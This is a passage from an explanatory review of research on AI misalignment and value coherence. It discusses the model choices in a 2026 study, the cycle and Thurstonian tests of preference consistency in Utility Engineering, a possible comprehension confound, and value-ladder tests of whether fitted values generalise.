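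*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) avoids the problem of mixed designs by testing only dense models. It selects a recent model from each of Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, using a rule fixed in advance to guard against choosing models that fit a hypothesis, then adds older Qwen and Gemma models to give a range of sizes. Its Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters are from Gemma 3, but the one with 31 billion is from Gemma 4, so a difference in the largest model could come from its newer generation rather than its size. The Qwen models also mix generations, but two of the three, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, share a generation and allow one cleaner comparison.

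### Do preferences become more coherent?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that language models develop value systems as they grow. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices were consistent. In one test, they looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of outcomes.

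They also fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average value of 1, y has 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that these fitted values predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also expressed their preferences with more confidence and kept them more consistent when the comparison was presented differently.

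Part of this trend could come from better comprehension. A small model that doesn't understand two outcomes may choose according to which comes first or how they are worded. No set of values will predict those choices well, and the fit improves once the model can reliably understand the question. The curve would then rise even if the underlying preferences had no particular organisation. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask each model factual questions about the same outcomes and compare only choices between outcomes it showed it understood.

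*Incoherent Values?* (2026) raises a different objection, that fitting values to a fixed list of choices doesn't show that they extend to new cases. It uses "value ladders", which vary one relevant property of a statement over seven steps, with the original in the middle. If the original statement is that a charity saves 100 people, the ladder might run from 5 people to 5,000. A model with coherent values should prefer each step to the one below it. Across 100 ladders, models were less coherent than earlier work had suggested, and whether a model reasoned before answering seemed to matter more than its size. A small model that reasons could therefore be more coherent than a larger one that answers at once, so comparisons across sizes have to hold the reasoning setting constant.
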